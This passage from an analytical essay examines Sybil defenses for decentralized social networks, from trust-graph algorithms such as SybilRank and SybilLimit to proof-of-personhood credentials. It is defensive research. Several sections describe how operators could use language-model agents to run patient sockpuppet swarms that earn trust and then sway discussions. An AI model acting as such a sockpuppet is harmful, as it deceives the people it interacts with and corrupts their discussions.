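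A higher restart weight helps too. With $a$ at 0.5, the false pair's share falls to 14%, but honest accounts several steps from A also receive much less. With no restart, the visitor would eventually step from B to S1 and never leave the false pair, so the false accounts would end up with all the trust. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted accounts essential for this reason, and warn that none of them must belong to the attacker. In their simulations, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when 70% of participants were colluding against it.

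### Bounds for each attack edge

EigenTrust gives scores, but a defender may want to know how many false accounts could get in. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) limits that number without a central authority. Douceur's result does not apply to this method because it assumes that participants already know some of the others.

Each account in SybilGuard sends a "random route" through the graph. A random route is like a random walk, except that each account decides in advance where to send routes, so a route that arrives from a given friend always goes on to the same next friend. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore merge and stay together. The verifier, an account that wants to check a stranger, accepts the stranger only if their routes meet.

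Honest accounts' routes usually meet because honest people are well connected. A false account's route can reach the honest part of the graph only through an attack edge. All the routes that come through one attack edge merge, and honest accounts along the merged route will register only a limited number of them. Beyond that limit, creating more accounts behind the edge doesn't get more of them accepted.

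The routes must be about 2,000 steps long to meet reliably in a network of a million people, and longer routes are more likely to stray into the false part of the graph. For a route of length $l$ in a network with $n$ honest accounts and $g$ attack edges, the chance of straying is at most $gl/n$. With 100 attack edges and a million honest accounts, this bound is 20% for a route of 2,000 steps and 0.2% for one of 20. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long route with many short ones and had the verifier check whether any of its routes ended on the same link as one of the stranger's.

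Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank, described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, for a company that can see its whole network. It gives all the initial trust to a few accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. In a network of $n$ accounts, the process stops after roughly $\log n$ rounds, before much trust can leak across the attack edges. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that an account can't rank high simply by having many friends, and staff inspect the lowest-ranked accounts.

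| Method | Most false accounts let through per attack edge | With a million honest accounts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | $O(\sqrt{n}\log n)$ | About 2,000 | Fast mixing, and fewer than about 15,000 attack edges |
| SybilLimit | $O(\log n)$ | About 10 | Fast mixing, and fewer than about 100,000 attack edges |
| SybilRank | $O(\log n)$ ranked above honest accounts | No figure given | Fast mixing, randomly placed attack edges and two-way friendships |

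The notation $O(\log n)$ means that the limit grows very slowly, at most in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. "Fast mixing" means that a random walk's position soon depends very little on where it began, because no large group of honest people is nearly cut off from the rest. The guarantees for SybilGuard and SybilLimit hold with high probability for almost all honest verifiers. The exceptions include those very close to an attack edge.

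SybilLimit is nearly as good as any method based on mixing can be. Yu and colleagues proved that no such method can reduce the number of false accounts per attack edge to zero. In a network of a million people, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges before the false accounts accepted by SybilLimit outnumbered the honest ones, compared with 500 for SybilGuard.

### How scarce are attack edges?

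The bounds are only useful if honest people seldom link to false accounts. In SybilGuard, Yu and colleagues required each link to join people with a strong connection, such as colleagues or relatives, who trusted each other not to launch a Sybil attack. They explicitly distinguished this from friendship in an online chat room. A follow on Mastodon or Bluesky is usually much closer to the latter.

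Links of that weaker kind are cheap. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) cites a market where attackers could connect their false accounts with 1,000 users for $26 or less. If SybilLimit accepted ten false accounts for each link, those 1,000 links could get 10,000 accounts accepted, at about a quarter of a cent each. The price is more than a decade old, and some of the "users" for sale may have been false themselves, but a government could easily afford the links even at a hundred times that price.

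Attackers also don't need to route many false accounts through each link to a real user. According to Cao and colleagues, a study of the Chinese network RenRen found that 70% of the false accounts it detected had no links to other false accounts. Each had connected to real users on its own. A guarantee of no more than ten false accounts per attack edge doesn't restrict an operator whose accounts each have at least one attack edge. A swarm of 1,000 accounts with 20 real followers each would have 20,000 attack edges, and SybilLimit's bound would allow it 200,000 accounts.

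In *SoK*, a survey of these defences, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues tested how many attack edges it takes to hide the boundary between honest and false accounts. They took a map of 63,392 Facebook users in New Orleans, made an exact copy to serve as the false region, and simulated an attacker who attempted as many links between the two as there were friendships in the original. They then estimated conductance, which is low when some large part of a network has few links to the rest.

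| | Attack edges | Estimated conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1% of attempts succeed | 8,119 | 0.005 |
| 10% of attempts succeed | 81,434 | 0.020 |

At a success rate of 1%, the boundary was obvious. At 10%, the combined network looked as well connected as the original, although each false account had on average only 1.3 links to honest people. Alvisi and colleagues also concluded that real networks do not mix as fast as the guarantees require, because they consist of close communities that are fairly loosely connected to each other. Yu and colleagues had found that walks on three real networks, including Friendster and LiveJournal, mixed well within 10 to 20 steps, so researchers disagree about how far real networks meet the mixing requirement.

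SybilRank has still worked in practice. Cao and colleagues ran it on a 2011 snapshot of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were false, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were false, so the ranking would save Tuenti's 14 inspectors a great deal of work. Above the lowest 200,000, the proportion of false accounts fell sharply to about 50% and then 10%, which Cao and colleagues attribute to false accounts that had befriended many real users.

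Íntegro tries to deal with those accounts by predicting which real users are likely to accept a stranger's friend request, using details such as how many friends they have and how recently they updated their profiles, and giving their links less weight. An operator who changes how false accounts behave still can't control the real people who befriend them. In a later test at Tuenti, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were false, compared with 43% for SybilRank. SybilRank had done much better in the earlier trial. Attackers may have become better at making friends since then, but the two trials used different data, which may also have been prepared differently.

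Language models weaken the reasoning behind these methods more than they weaken the mathematics. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for accounts that were "crafted and maintained at a low cost" and therefore could not befriend many real users. A human operator had to spend months remembering people, answering them and being good company to make friends. An agent can do this for hundreds of people at once, so an account that takes little effort to run can now also befriend many real users. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, comments written by language models persuaded strangers, and no user said that the comments seemed machine-written.

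None of these studies measured how often people follow back an account run by a language model, so it's unclear how much easier attack edges have become to get. The Iranian accounts that attracted nearly 80,000 followers in six months suggest that attack edges are not hard to get, though some of those followers may have been fake too. Bluesky's starter packs, lists of recommended accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once, could give an operator hundreds of attack edges if a popular pack included a single sockpuppet.

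### Trust signals on today's networks

Alvisi and colleagues recommend giving each user a list of the accounts that seem most trustworthy from that user's position, a more modest goal than sorting the whole network into honest and false accounts. EigenTrust can produce such a list if the restart is at the user's own account. Different users would get different lists, so nobody would have to decide whom the entire network should trust.

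Some Nostr apps and relays already use a simpler version, usually called a web of trust. Nostr cannot screen people at registration, so its users need such filters more than most. An app can count how many of the people a reader follows also follow a stranger, and hide the stranger's replies from that reader if the number is too low. To avoid storing spam, a relay can accept posts only from people its owner follows and the people they follow.

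These filters measure closeness, and closeness is easy to get if a single link is enough. Suppose Alice follows 200 people, and each of them independently has a 1% chance of following back a friendly sockpuppet. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

Requiring three of Alice's 200 friends to follow the account would reduce the chance to about 32%. But Alice also wouldn't see anything an honest newcomer wrote until three of her friends followed the newcomer.

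Fediseer applies vouching to servers. It was created in response to a flood of automated registrations in 2023 on Lemmy, fediverse software for discussion forums, and is used mainly by Lemmy administrators. An administrator can guarantee that another server is not a spam server. Each server has one guarantor, so the guarantees form chains that lead back to Fediseer itself, and withdrawing one guarantee removes the guaranteed status of every server further along that chain. Administrators can separately endorse or censure servers for any reason. Other administrators can turn this information into lists of servers to accept or block.

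Requiring a guarantee makes an operator's own spam server less useful, because another administrator has to risk their reputation to vouch for it. Guarantees do little against sockpuppets on good servers, since guarantors vouch for how a server is run, not for each account. The owner of a new server may also struggle to find a guarantor if they know no other administrators.

Bluesky has several account-level signals. Anyone who owns a web domain can use it as their username, which shows that they control that domain. In April 2025 the company added blue checks for accounts it considers authentic and notable. It also lets selected organizations, called trusted verifiers, issue checks, so a newspaper can verify its own journalists. A check becomes invalid if the account changes its username or display name, so nobody can keep the check while renaming the account to impersonate someone else.

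Verification is useful against operations such as Matryoshka, which impersonated professors and political candidates who had not yet joined Bluesky. It doesn't help much against a swarm of invented nurses and retired teachers, because most honest users have no check mark either, so readers have no reason to suspect an account without one. Verification also concentrates power in Bluesky, which decides which verifiers its app recognizes, although other apps can choose differently.

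Labelers give users more choice over which accounts they see. A labeler might tag accounts that follow thousands of people within days, and its subscribers can then hide those accounts or see a warning on them. Each label records the operator's judgement, so its value depends on who the operator is and how they made that judgement. Labels help only subscribers, so people who have never heard of the labeler see the same posts as before. A dishonest group can also run a labeler and label its critics as bots.

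An invitation tree records who invited whom. Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, publishes its tree, so moderators who find a spammer can check who invited the spammer and whom the spammer invited. Mastodon servers also record which member invited an account, but only for invitations to that server. Cao and colleagues note that because Tuenti was invitation-only, every false account there began with at least one link, to its inviter, which made isolated accounts less common.

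A large branch of the tree doesn't prove an attack because, as Yu and colleagues point out, an honest person can also bring in many honest people, directly or indirectly. If moderators removed whole branches, hundreds of people could lose their accounts because of one bad invitation near the top. People might also stop inviting anyone they don't know well.

### Bought and patient reputations

An operator can buy followers instead of earning trust. If a system only counts followers, a few thousand accounts like those on the Dutch trap server would make a new account look established. EigenTrust resists this better, because follows from accounts with no trust add nothing to an account's score. A seller would have to provide followers who already have trust, and would presumably charge more for them.

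An operator can also buy whole accounts, with their age and followers. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (August 2026) reported that openly fraudulent markets for accounts had continued to grow since late 2024. DomainTools sells security services, so it has an interest in reporting threats, but IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts shows that there are customers.

Patient attackers are even harder to defend against. Yu and colleagues warn in both papers that false accounts can behave well at first and attack later, so monitoring past behaviour is not enough. In the SybilGuard paper, they add that the damage can far exceed the earlier contribution. In a storage network, for example, a participant could store other people's backups for a year and then delete them all. A sockpuppet on a Mastodon server could similarly spend a year recommending books and welcoming newcomers, then use its reputation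 in a single argument about which candidate to support.

Maintaining an account with a good record used to take a person a year of evenings. With a language model, the only cost is computing, and an operator can run fifty of these accounts and decide later what to use them for. Until then, their posts are harmless or even helpful, so moderators have nothing to remove, and honest people who follow the accounts are acting reasonably.

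### Stolen accounts and the "share.google" wave

Stealing an account is the fastest way to get a reputation, because the account already has real followers who trust it. In SybilLimit's model, a hijacked account counts as false, so each link to it from an honest person becomes an attack edge. If the account had 200 such links and each allowed ten false accounts, one stolen password could in theory get 2,000 false accounts accepted. Boshmaf and colleagues exclude hijacking from the attacks Íntegro is meant to stop, and refer readers to separate systems for detecting it.

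The hijackers who took over Bluesky accounts in spring 2026 seem to have chosen them for their owners' reputations. Joseph Bodnar of ISD told the *New York Times* (reprinted in The Star) that hijackers on X usually took over random, obscure accounts, while those on Bluesky sought out people who were moderately known or respected.

The wave of hijackings that hit Mastodon servers in mid-October was much cruder. The messages mentioned dozens of people at a time and contained malicious links that began with a Google domain and led through Google's sharing service, share.google. IFTAS suggested that users filter out "share.google", but noted that this would also hide harmless links shared from Google's products.

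On 21 October, Jürgen Hubert received one of the messages from an account on the server mstdn.social. Hubert (2026) wrote that the account seemed to have belonged to a real person but had been inactive since 2022, and he wondered whether user data had leaked. Managing Barista and Janitor again blamed reused passwords exposed in data breaches at other sites, and noted that some of the hijacked accounts had been inactive for years. Jerry of infosec.exchange thought the passwords probably came from malware on users' own computers. Both explanations could be right, and neither requires a break-in at a Mastodon server.

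A reputation system would have given many of these accounts high scores. They were years old, real people had registered them, and some still had followers who had known the original owners. Every link in the trust graph had been made in good faith, but someone else now controlled the accounts. There is no sign that language models wrote the messages, which were repetitive enough for administrators to find with a database search. One administrator, who posts as Treatnik, shared a search for posts since 15 October that mentioned at least ten people and contained the word "google", and warned that it might also find a few innocent posts.

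In the TechHub case that Hof describes, the staff couldn't simply ban the accounts that were sending spam, because they had been hijacked from real users. Deleting a hijacked account, unlike deleting a sockpuppet, may destroy years of someone's posts and friendships. Moderators need a measure that stops the intruder and that the owner can undo.

Administrators mostly chose to lock accounts. On 18 October, the Wandering Shop announced that it would lock all its unused accounts that evening, although it knew of none that were sending spam. Jerry's database command replaces the passwords of inactive accounts, but skips accounts that use two-factor authentication or have connected through an app within six months. In the spring, Bluesky had suspended some hijacked accounts until their owners reset them. Many owners learned of the hijacking only when they were locked out.

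These measures treat inactivity as a risk, whereas reputation systems often reward an account's age. A system could combine the two by letting trust fade while an account is unused, or by suspending that trust after a sudden change, such as when an account that has been silent for four years mentions 40 strangers. Checking for sudden changes would easily have caught this wave. It would work less well if the intruder first had a language model study the account's old posts and spend a few weeks posting in the owner's style on the usual subjects.

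### Newcomers and isolated people

When trust is hard to earn, honest newcomers struggle to earn it too. Kamvar and colleagues intended EigenTrust to give newcomers no advantage, because otherwise anyone with a bad reputation could discard it and start again under a new name. But EigenTrust can't distinguish a newcomer from a known spammer, because its formula turns negative ratings into zeros and both can have a score of zero.

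People with few connections can stay that way for years. Ten refugees might join a Mastodon server together, write in their own language and follow mainly one another, with one local volunteer following one of them. Their follow graph would look the same as that of ten sockpuppets with one attack edge, so no calculation based only on the graph could tell the two groups apart. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, EigenTrust gave high scores to accounts near its pre-trusted ones, but more than 9,400 of 10,000 honest accounts got low scores indistinguishable from those of the false accounts.

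Choosing the initial trusted accounts from many communities reduces this problem. At Tuenti, Cao and colleagues used a program to find 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each and gave initial trust to those that passed. They also postponed judging very new users, who would have looked fake only because they had not had time to make friends. This delay also gives a swarm time to act. Choosing trusted accounts this way on the fediverse would require somebody to find and check suitable people in every small language community, including those whose language no moderator reads.

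Another remedy is to look at how people respond to a newcomer. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a system tested at Facebook that examines whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people answer. It achieved an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) proposes improving on earlier trust-graph defences by giving less weight to the links of accounts that have received negative feedback, such as rejected friend requests.

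Mastodon and Bluesky have less of this evidence, because most accounts accept followers automatically and so never reject anyone. Blocks could serve instead. Jeong and colleagues note that Bluesky makes each person's block list public by default, so anyone could count how many people have blocked an account. But a swarm could use hundreds of accounts to block a person it wanted to silence, and people who often face harassment might lose reputation because their harassers had blocked them. A fair system would have to weight each block by how trusted the blocking account is, which brings back the original problem of deciding whom to trust.

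The penalty also matters less if a low score doesn't exclude anyone. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, distinguish between detecting false accounts and tolerating them. A tolerant system accepts that some accounts are false and limits how much harm each can do. For instance, a server could let newcomers post freely to followers and reply to anyone who writes to them first, but mention only five strangers a day until a few established members have replied to them. Most newcomers would never reach the limit. The same limit, applied to accounts returning from a long absence, would have stopped messages like those in the share.google wave, which mentioned at least 30 people each. It would barely hinder a swarm trying to influence one small discussion.

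## Proof of personhood

A server could ask an account's owner for proof of personhood instead of inferring from follows and replies whether the owner is a real person. This relies on a trusted authority, called the issuer, which checks that each applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before and gives them a digital credential to use on many sites.

### Four meanings of "verified"

| Claim | A possible check | What the check leaves open |
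|---|---|---|
| A human is present | A live selfie | Whether the same human has already passed fifty times |
| The holder is a distinct person | An iris scan, compared with everyone else's | Who the person is |
| The holder is a named person | A passport | Whether the person has other accounts, unless the site keeps a list of names |
| The holder wrote the post | Watching the person write | Very little, but hardly any site could do it |

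Proof of personhood aims to show that the holder of a credential is a distinct person, which is the most useful claim against a swarm. The proof does not show who wrote a post. Alice can open an account with a genuine credential and then let a language model write everything on it. A Brazilian who uses a model to translate posts would rightly pass the same check.

Evidence that a human is present goes out of date quickly. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began offering a check for Zoom calls to business customers in October 2026. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes how the check compares an earlier photograph from World's scanner with a live selfie and the video feed, then puts a "Human" badge on the caller's picture. The badge lasts 24 hours, or 30 days if the employer extends it. A social media account may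 last ten years after the check at sign-up.

### The personhood-credentials proposal

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known general proposal. Its 32 authors worked at OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and identity organizations, among others. Under its definition, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential and makes holders renew it or prove again that it is theirs. The credential gives its holder a different pseudonym on each service. Neither the services nor the issuer can connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

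A system can limit people to one account each without protecting their privacy, or protect their privacy without limiting their accounts. *BioBind* (2026), which proposes a way to tie biometric checks to anonymous credentials, notes that formal definitions treat uniqueness and unlinkability as separate properties. A site that stores everyone's passport number can stop repeat registrations, but its operators can identify every user. A site that gives anonymous tokens to anyone who asks collects no identifying information, but it can't stop one person from registering many times.

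Adler and colleagues rely on their claim that AI systems can neither pass as people offline nor break the best cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs an offline step, though it could be one the person completed earlier, such as visiting an office to get a passport. The cryptography assumes that certain mathematical problems will stay hard for both people and machines.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each with its own limit on how many credentials a person can get. If there were only one, anybody who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. If a site accepts three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts, which they consider acceptable because it is still far fewer than a hundred.

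Adler and colleagues devote much of their proposal to warnings about what could go wrong. They endorse no existing system, though they cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant example of related technology. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which sets out a rival design, classes the proposal as a concept and a framework without a deployment. Schroeder and colleagues call proof of humanity "no panacea" because millions of people online lack identification, biometrics endanger privacy and intruders can hijack verified accounts. They still rank stronger evidence of where posts come from among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive.

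### How issuers tell people apart

World uses a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs a person's face and irises. If the irises do not match any already enrolled, the person gets a World ID, a credential stored on their phone. This system can include the many people without passports, since nearly everyone has irises. But people cannot replace their irises if the data leaks, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that a scanner does only what its maker claims. In its white paper, World says it expects determined attackers to spoof or compromise the Orb (quoted in *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024).

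World has verified about 18 million people by its own count, according to *Clear Human Web*. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing Business Insider, puts this at less than 2% of the one billion the company hoped for when it launched in 2023. Enrolling requires an in-person scan by an Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app offers three types of proof, but Proof of Human still requires the scan.

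Checking government documents does not require a new scanner. Many passports contain a chip with the holder's details and the issuing state's digital signature. An app can read the chip and prove that the signature is valid without passing on the details. The issuer of the personhood credential records that the passport has been used so that nobody can enrol with it twice. However, someone with two nationalities may have two passports and so be able to enrol twice, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document.

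They also mention the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app for official credentials, as one of several projects that try to disclose as little as possible. Disclosing little does not by itself limit anyone to one account. If Alice's wallet proves only that she is over 18, she can use that proof to open fifty accounts. To limit her to one, the wallet would also have to give each site a code that stays the same whenever she returns.

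Other systems ask people to vouch for one another. Molly White, a writer on cryptocurrency, names BrightID and Proof of Humanity among the projects that try to stop Sybil attacks. Vouching doesn't require an iris database or a passport office. But Adler and colleagues warn that a web of trust can show that somebody exists but cannot easily show that they have enrolled only once. For example, Alice's colleagues could honestly vouch for one of her identities and her climbing club for another.

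A "pseudonym party" relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People gather at the same time in different towns, and each leaves with one credential. No one has to give a name or a fingerprint, but anyone who is ill or at work that day gets no credential. Idena, a cryptocurrency project that launched in August 2019, tried to do the same online.

### Idena's paid puppets

Idena required all its participants to take a test simultaneously every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, picking in each the arrangement of pictures that made a sensible story. This came close to meeting two of the conditions in Douceur's theorem, because everyone took the test at once and people differ far less in attention span than in computing power. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that unusually quick people could maintain two accounts, or very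 rarely three.

The puzzles kept bots out from the launch to May 2022, the period studied, but they probably no longer do, because models have become better at reading images. To discourage people from selling accounts, the designers also locked up 20% of each account's earnings. The seller could withdraw these earnings after the sale, which would destroy the account the buyer had just paid for.

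People on Idena rented out their participation. Each round of tests paid a median reward of about $14, in Idena's currency, for less than half an hour's work. Operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers, found people willing to take the tests for local wages. The estimated median wage was $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay the going rate and keep most of the reward. The operators held the secret keys that controlled the accounts, and some distributed modified software that hid the keys from the people taking the tests. One operator recruited more than 500 people, and another had over 1,400 paid accounts.

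By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The top three controlled about 19% of the accounts. Real humans had passed the tests, as the system required.

Some participants had knowingly joined a pool to avoid running the software themselves. In the public transaction records, they looked the same as members who had never heard of a secret key. Two of the three authors hold Idena's currency, and one of these two founded the project, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. Their evidence comes from a system that paid people to enrol. A Mastodon server would not pay them, but a swarm's operator could.

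### Regulators and payments for scans

World has also paid people in its own cryptocurrency to enrol, and several regulators have decided that this makes the participants' consent invalid. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court gave this reason in May 2025 when it ordered the deletion of the biometric data collected there. The Philippines' privacy commission called the payments "undue influence" and in October 2025 ordered World to stop. ID Tech's *Brazil Bans World ID Crypto Program* describes a narrower order that, from 25 January 2025, prohibited paying Brazilians to enrol.

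Thailand's data regulator objected to both the scans and the payments, and told World's parent company to delete 1.2 million iris scans (The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*). Thai officials had earlier inspected a scanning site in Bangkok and arrested several people nearby on suspicion of running an unlicensed cryptocurrency exchange (DL News' *Sam Altman’s World faces fresh wave of scrutiny in Thailand and Colombia*). In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered an end to the scanning for a different reason, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

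Spain temporarily halted the scans in 2024 after complaints about consent and data from minors, and a court upheld the decision, as JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024) reports. In February 2026, days before World planned to restart in Barcelona, the Spanish regulator warned that the new operation could also break EU data law. PPC Land notes that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law.

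Such orders do not always last. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments had already lifted some earlier restrictions. But if a server accepted only World IDs, newcomers from some countries might have no legal way to get one.

### How one person gets one account

A site can limit each person to one account without learning who they are. Adler and colleagues sketch a method for this that uses a list of keys, a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier.

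1. Her phone creates a long random secret, $s$, and calculates a matching public key. The secret stays on the phone.
2. The issuer checks that Alice has not enrolled before and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It records that her passport or iris has been used, but does not need to record which key is hers.
3. When she signs up, her phone sends b.example a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret behind one of the keys on the list. The proof does not reveal which key.
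4. Her phone also sends a nullifier, $N$, which it calculates from her secret and the name of the setting:

$$N = H(s, \text{setting})$$

5. The server checks the proof and looks for $N$ in its records. If it finds $N$ there, Alice already has an account.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Alice can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours without saying which is red. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks Alice whether they were swapped. They repeat this 20 times. Someone who couldn't see the difference would guess right every time only about once in a million attempts. The proof on Alice's phone uses different mathematics, but it similarly shows b.example that her key is on the list without revealing which key is hers. If the list contains a million keys, the server learns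 only that the applicant is one of a million people.

$H$ is a hash, the same kind of scrambling function that proof of work uses. The same inputs always give the same output, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from $N$ to $s$. With "b.example" and "c.example" as the settings, the nullifiers might look like this (real ones are much longer):

| Sign-up | Setting | Nullifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
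| Alice | b.example | 7f3a | Accepted |
| Alice again | b.example | 7f3a | Refused |
| Ben | b.example | e04d | Accepted |
| Alice | c.example | 19c2 | Accepted |

The administrators of b.example and c.example could compare their records and still not discover that 7f3a and 19c2 belong to the same person. The zero-knowledge proof also has to show that $N$ came from the same secret as the key on the list. Otherwise Alice could send a new random number each time.

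The secret must be long and random. If it were a nine-digit passport number, anyone could calculate the nullifier for each of the billion possibilities and find the one that matched Alice's. The issuer must not know the secret, or it could look Alice up on any server.

A site can allow more than one account by adding a counter to the calculation:

$$N_i = H(s, \text{setting}, i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

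With $k = 3$, Alice gets three nullifiers that look unrelated, so she can keep her posts about software apart from her posts about an illness. If she asks for a fourth account, she has to reuse one of the three.

If Alice loses her phone and the issuer simply adds a new key for her, her new secret changes her nullifiers everywhere. She can then open a second account on b.example, and a banned spammer could return the same way. The issuer can prevent part of this by cancelling the old key, but then it needs a record of which key was Alice's. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry dates so that the issuer can keep less information. Expiry dates create the same problem if each renewal comes with a new secret, unless the accounts opened with the old secret expire too.

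### One server or the whole network

On Facebook, "one account per person" has a clear meaning. On the fediverse, its meaning depends on the setting in the formula.

If every server uses its own name, each credential works once on each server. An operator who rents ten credentials can use them on 10,000 servers to get

$$10 \times 10{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

accounts. If the owners charged $10 a month, the whole swarm would cost $100 a month to verify, or a tenth of a cent per account. No server would have more than ten of the accounts, and each would have passed the check properly. Spread evenly over 180 servers, the Pravda operation's 2,500 accounts would have required only 14 people's credentials.

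If all the servers use the same setting, such as "fediverse", ten credentials give ten accounts in total. The Pravda operation would then have needed about 2,500 people. A ban on one server would also apply to the same person on the others, which no fediverse ban does today.

This stronger limit reduces privacy because Alice's nullifier is now the same on every server. When she tries to open a second account, the new server finds her nullifier in the shared records and can see which account she already has, even if it turns her away. Someone who abandoned an account to escape a stalker could not start again unnoticed. Allowing each person three nullifiers for the whole network would restore some freedom to start again, but an attacker who rented ten credentials could then open 30 accounts.

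The servers would also need to share their records. If two servers accept the same nullifier before either receives the other's records, someone has to decide which account stays. And b.example could not rely on a.example's statement that its users had been verified, since a dishonest owner could make that statement about 10,000 invented people. Each account would have to carry a proof that every server could check independently.

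The most serious problem for a decentralized network is that its servers would have to agree on which issuers to trust. Suppose they accept five. Ten people who enrol with all five get 50 credentials, and because each credential has a different secret, the nullifiers don't reveal which ones belong to the same person. If one of the five issuers is corrupt, it can add any number of keys to its own list. Servers could each choose their own issuers, but then an account verified on one server would be unverified on some others.

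When the aim is a fair count, a much smaller setting avoids most of these problems. If b.example holds a poll on whether to block another server, the setting can be that one poll. Someone who rents ten credentials gets only ten votes, however many servers the voters come from. Only b.example has to keep the records and choose the issuers, and nobody can link a person's vote to their vote in the next poll. This would protect small servers from sockpuppets in formal votes, but not in the discussion beforehand.

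### Renting and coercion

Many credential systems periodically make people prove that a credential is still theirs. World has a face check that runs on the user's phone. *BioBind* also describes draft specifications, current at the end of October 2026, for a check in a sealed-off part of a cloud server. The server would receive the raw face images and sign the result, and a proof would tie it to the credential and the site's request.

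Periodic re-verification works against thieves and people who sell a credential outright, but it does little about someone who rents one out and will look into the camera once a month. Idena's participants re-verified themselves every few weeks for the operators who paid them. If a site does not limit how many accounts each credential can open, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a machine.

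Renting credentials costs money, and the supply is limited. If each credential could verify only one account across the whole network, a thousand accounts would cost $10,000 a month at $10 per credential. That would bankrupt most spam businesses, though a government could pay it. Each ban would also force the operator to find another willing person. With one issuer and a network-wide limit, the Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in 2026 could have verified only a fraction of its thousands of accounts with its hundreds of staff.

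People with authority over others can get their credentials without paying for them. An employer or an army can order its people to hand them over, and a parent can use a child's. One of Idena's operators photographed children taking the tests, although Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether anybody paid the children or they thought it was a game. No cryptographic check can detect whether a holder is acting willingly or out of fear.

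### Verified accounts run by agents

A personhood credential does not keep agents off a network, because its holder can give an agent the account's password after signing up. Readers might even trust the agent more because of the account's badge, so a server that adds badges needs to explain what they mean.

Adler and colleagues accept that a person with one verified account can still post machine-written falsehoods. They argue that the credential limits the damage because that person cannot supply the crowd of independent-looking accounts that would make the falsehoods seem popular. This argument fails if each server counts accounts separately, since one person could then hold a verified account on every server.

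Another suggested use of credentials is to show that a declared agent has a real person behind it. World began testing this in March 2026 with Agent Kit, which lets people prove that they are directing their agents, according to Ars Technica's *World ID wants you to put a cryptographically unique human identity* (2026). A site could then allow each person five agents and hold that person responsible for them. This is useful for agents whose operators declare them, but a sockpuppet's operator would use the credential to present the account as human.

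A hijacked account would keep its owner's genuine credential. Schroeder and colleagues recommend periodic re-verification to limit hijacking. If the owner had to pass a face check before a long-silent account could post again, a thief could not post with a stolen password alone.

### People who cannot or will not enrol

Some people have no passport, live far from an Orb, or belong to a religious or political minority that has good reasons to avoid official databases. Refugees may lose their documents while fleeing. A government can also refuse credentials to dissidents or keep the scanning equipment out of the country.

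Defenders reply that several issuers can cover different groups, and that sites can make verification optional. A server might let everyone post but count only verified people in polls. But optional checks can still become compulsory in practice. Once most accounts have a badge, readers start to suspect those without one, and Adler and colleagues warn that people without credentials may find their posts dismissed as disinformation. Accepting more issuers also gives each swarm operator more credentials to rent.

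A small server could also admit people without a credential, through a written application or an introduction from a member. The swarm would try that route too, but moderators would have fewer applications to read. The reduction depends on how many honest newcomers have a credential, and most do not have a World ID, since only 18 million exist.

### Surveillance

The cryptography can hide Alice's identity from b.example, but not from whoever scanned her eyes or read her passport. An issuer that keeps its enrolment records has a list of people who might be using anonymous accounts. The police would be interested in that list even if nobody could match the names to the accounts. Sites can still recognize visitors by their network addresses and browsers. A dishonest site could also claim that a credential needs renewing and ask for a photograph of a passport.

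People may keep quiet if they merely believe someone can trace them. A dissident has no practical way to check a zero-knowledge proof, and a mistake could mean prison. Publishing the software lets experts check it on everyone's behalf, though the dissident still has to trust the experts and the phone.

The argument for credentials is that the alternatives may be worse. Adler and colleagues fear that institutions overwhelmed by false accounts will demand full identity checks, and cite a Chinese proposal to connect people's online activity with their legal identities. A passport scan gives a site a person's name, date of birth and face, whereas a personhood credential shows only that the visitor is a person new to the site. This argument is persuasive where a site has already decided to check everyone, but much less so on a Mastodon server that now asks only for an email address, because the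 credential would be an additional demand.

### Dependence on an issuer

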